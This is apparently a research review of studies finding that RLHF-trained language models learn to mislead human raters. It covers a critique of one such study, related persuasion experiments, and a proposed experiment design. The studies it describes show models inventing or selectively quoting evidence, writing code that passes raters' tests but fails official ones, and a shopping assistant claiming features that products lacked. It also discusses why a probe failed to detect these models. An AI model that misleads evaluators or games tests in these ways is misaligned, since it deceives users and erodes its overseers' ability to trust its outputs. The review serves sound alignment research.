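In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but raters found the evidence it invented after training more believable. In one example, both versions made up support for a wrong answer about a character called Park. A rater dismissed the first version's evidence as irrelevant but thought the second version's evidence directly stated how good Park's disguise was. The trained model also quoted real lines selectively, which even raters who checked the passage found hard to catch.

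The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other, which alerted raters to the mistake. After training, it usually kept to one side, and its reasoning had subtler flaws, such as a doubtful causal claim.

In programming, wrong solutions from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas wrong solutions from the earlier version usually failed the first. This was not because the trained model's programs were closer to correct. On one problem, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier version's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

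The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on their tests, which the model had become good at passing. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The programming reward explains much of this. It gave credit for passing two simple tests but not for handling difficult cases, so it favoured programs that would also pass a rater's simple tests. The result is good evidence about what happens when a reward misses the same errors as the raters, but weaker evidence about rewards learned from raters, because the researchers wrote this one by hand.

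### Why the probe found nothing

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used this method on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. It scored 99.3% there, on a measure where 50% is chance. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, it did little better than chance, even after Wen and colleagues switched to a more flexible probe and searched for the best settings.

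A method that catches planted behaviour may therefore miss misleading answers that arise in training. The probe would also fail if the model wasn't concealing known errors. A sleeper agent has learned two ways of writing code and switches between them, which creates a clear difference in its internal activity for a probe to detect. That difference would be absent in a model that writes every program the same way and doesn't distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones. But the failure of one kind of probe can't establish this explanation, because the model could represent its mistakes in a form that the probe missed.

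The researchers call the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U standing for "unintended". "Unintended" here means that the developers did not set out to train a misleading model, whether or not the model itself intended anything.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), which appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the original paper.

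Rerunning the reading task with the general reward reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the models trained in the rerun gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which the original team had not noticed. On questions with two options in random order, a model that always answers B is right about half the time, so its accuracy alone does not reveal this bias.

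A possible reason is in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o's answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o makes mistakes, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so the estimate is probably close.

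The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check its quotations. For most questions, the policy could only guess and then write a plausible defence, and the reward did not discourage it from inventing evidence.

Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these limits. That is slightly unfair, since an appendix table of training data lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the main text describes a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would have guessed from the table that the reward model was scoring arguments about a story it was not given.

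The team then repeated the training with the general reward but made three changes. It gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering instead of after. This time the reward and accuracy both increased, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%.

### The original team's reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because the reward model was meant to imitate human supervisors, who often cannot read a long source before rating an answer. The team also argues that popular training software routinely truncates long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. It points out that it never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. It maintains that the misleading behaviour was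 unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can search a story for a quotation, but a reward model without the story can't. The original team modelled the decision to withhold the story on an earlier study of debate, in which the human judges could not read the whole story either. But those judges had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were real. The reward model had no such tool, so it could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones.

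Cutting the policy's input is harder to defend as a simulation of human limits, because it restricts the model rather than the rater. Models do face questions they cannot answer from the information they have, and training should not teach them to bluff. But a test of whether ordinary RLHF favours persuasion over accuracy has to give the policy enough input to have a real chance of answering accurately.

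The control run that used true correctness as the reward complicates this objection. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn from them, perhaps because some wrong options are easy to rule out from the question alone. In that case, the information missing from the reward model's input did more damage than the information missing from the policy's.

### What the corrected run leaves open

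The re-examination covered one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it cannot show whether the corrected policy's mistakes had become more convincing to people. At 72% accuracy, the policy still got 28% of the answers wrong, and raters might have accepted more of these than before even though the policy had improved.

The corrected policy also had room for easy gains. Its starting accuracy of 49% was no better than guessing, although it could read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited preparatory training. Some of the rise to 72% may therefore come from reading ability that Llama 3.1 already had but the starting policy did not use. While such gains remain, a policy can easily earn more reward by giving better answers. Policies trained on LLM judges have improved at first and exploited the judge only later, and the same might have happened here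 in a longer run.

A further test shows that the shortened stories cannot fully explain the reward hacking. The team kept the newer model and the reasoning step but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This conflicts with the re-examination's summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information. The newer model or the changed prompts must also have mattered, but the team lacked the computing budget to test them separately.

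Chandna and colleagues also used a stricter definition of reward hacking, which required accuracy to fall as the reward rose. In the original human study, accuracy hardly changed while approval rose, so raters were still misled. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance but which writes better arguments would pass this test and still mislead more people.

These objections apply less to the programming result, because its reward came from running tests, which don't depend on reading a story. However, the experiment's code cut off about 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged incomplete or densely written programs. Nobody has rerun this setting without those limits, but a reward that checks only two simple tests would favour superficially correct programs even without them.

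No one disputes that raters accepted more wrong answers after training, and the experiment credibly shows what can happen when the reward cannot detect errors. But the reading task provides little evidence of how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models, but they object to using these results to measure how large it is.

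### Later experiments

A policy can learn to state falsehoods even when the truth is in its prompt. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant saw a full table of prices and features, but the customer did not. A larger Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the conversation immediately afterwards. The researchers scored the purchase separately, with −1 for a product that lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

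As training went on, the simulated customer's satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Missing information cannot explain this, which answers one objection to the reading experiment. However, the customer could not check any claim before giving a rating, and it was a language model, whose ratings may differ from a person's.

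When the simulated customer rated the purchase after learning how it had turned out, training raised both satisfaction and the value of the purchases. Liang and colleagues also report better results for this method in an online study with real people. Delaying the rating helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake.

Persuasion experiments have used far more people, but they measure changes of opinion instead of accepted errors. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which language models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. One method sampled at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a reward model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. With open-weight models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Methods that made the models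 more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Because the researchers deliberately selected for persuasion, the result does not show that ordinary approval ratings do the same.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) examines the stages of training separately. Its 835 participants read texts on ten political questions. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would comply with requests for persuasive text. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on preference pairs in which the winning argument had changed readers' minds more than the losing one.

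Training on persuasive arguments increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. Training on preference pairs added another 0.03, which was not statistically significant. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect could be as large as roughly 0.24, so the study does not establish that preference training is harmless. The pairs also came from the same arguments as the previous stage, so they may have contained little new information for the model to learn.

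Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse, with a clear gain from the reward model and none from training on persuasive conversations. The difference may come from the data, the models or the format, since one study used conversations and the other used fixed texts. Neither result supports a general rule about which stage of training makes a model persuasive. The studies also can't settle whether RLHF raises the false positive rate, because they didn't ask people to judge whether an answer was correct.

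Other recent work suggests that people would have trouble protecting themselves from misleading models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. Raters who label preference data usually never find out whether an answer they approved was right, so experience may not make them much better at spotting an unreliable model.

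People may also give a more accurate assistant lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested the versions on a benchmark and with about 400 people. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model without such instructions. Yet people who discussed policy questions or drafted emails with the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. Training on such ratings could reduce accuracy, but people rated the two versions told to flatter users no higher than the ordinary one. Their tasks also differed from the benchmark, so we can't tell from their ratings how they would react to being corrected on a clear factual mistake.

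### A study that would settle more

A stronger experiment would combine real raters with a policy that has a fair chance of being right. It would use current models and questions whose known answers raters can't check quickly, such as questions about long technical documents or programs with hidden tests. Today's models would answer most QuALITY questions correctly, so the questions would need to be harder, with the starting model right perhaps half to two thirds of the time. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) similarly recommends questions that people cannot answer unaided, and suggests basing them on more documents than anyone can review in the time available.

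The policy and the reward model should both receive the complete material. Before training, the researchers should confirm that the policy does better than guessing and does not favour one answer position, and that the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones when given the source.

The reward should come from approvals that real raters gave under a realistic time limit, so that any weakness in it is one that people actually have. For comparison, the researchers would train the same starting model in three other ways:

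- with true correctness as the reward,
- with approvals from raters who had no time limit, and
- with approvals from hurried raters, but with the source hidden from the reward model.

If the false positive rate rises even with true correctness as the reward, rewarding approval is not the cause. If it rises with approval from hurried raters but not from unhurried ones, the time limit is the likely cause. The version with the hidden source would show how much of the original reading result came from the reward model's missing information. Each kind of training needs several runs, because a model may learn a trick in one run but not in another.

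New raters, who had no part in producing the reward, would then assess the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each rater would see a question only once and have 3, 10 or 30 minutes, chosen at random. If the misleading effect disappears at 30 minutes, that is a reason to give raters more time. It would be much more worrying if the effect persisted, since few teams can give raters even half an hour per label. The analysis should compare answers to questions that both the starting model and the trained model get wrong, and report how many correct answers raters accept.

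The sample has to be larger than in the original study. If raters accept 40% of the starting model's wrong answers, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% requires about 385 wrong answers from each model. Detecting a rise to 60% would require only about 95. For two models and all three time limits, the larger sample would take up to 550 hours of rating, almost four times as much as the original study. Each additional kind of training would add about 275 hours.

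The same experiment could also provide some evidence about intention. For each wrong answer that raters accept, the researchers can ask the trained model the same question in a new conversation, with the same source, and tell it that a program will check the answer against a key. If the model is wrong again, it was probably unable to answer correctly the first time. If it reliably answers correctly when told a program will check but defends the wrong answer to raters, it has the information it needs and uses it differently depending on who is checking. That would be much closer to deception than anything the original experiment measured.
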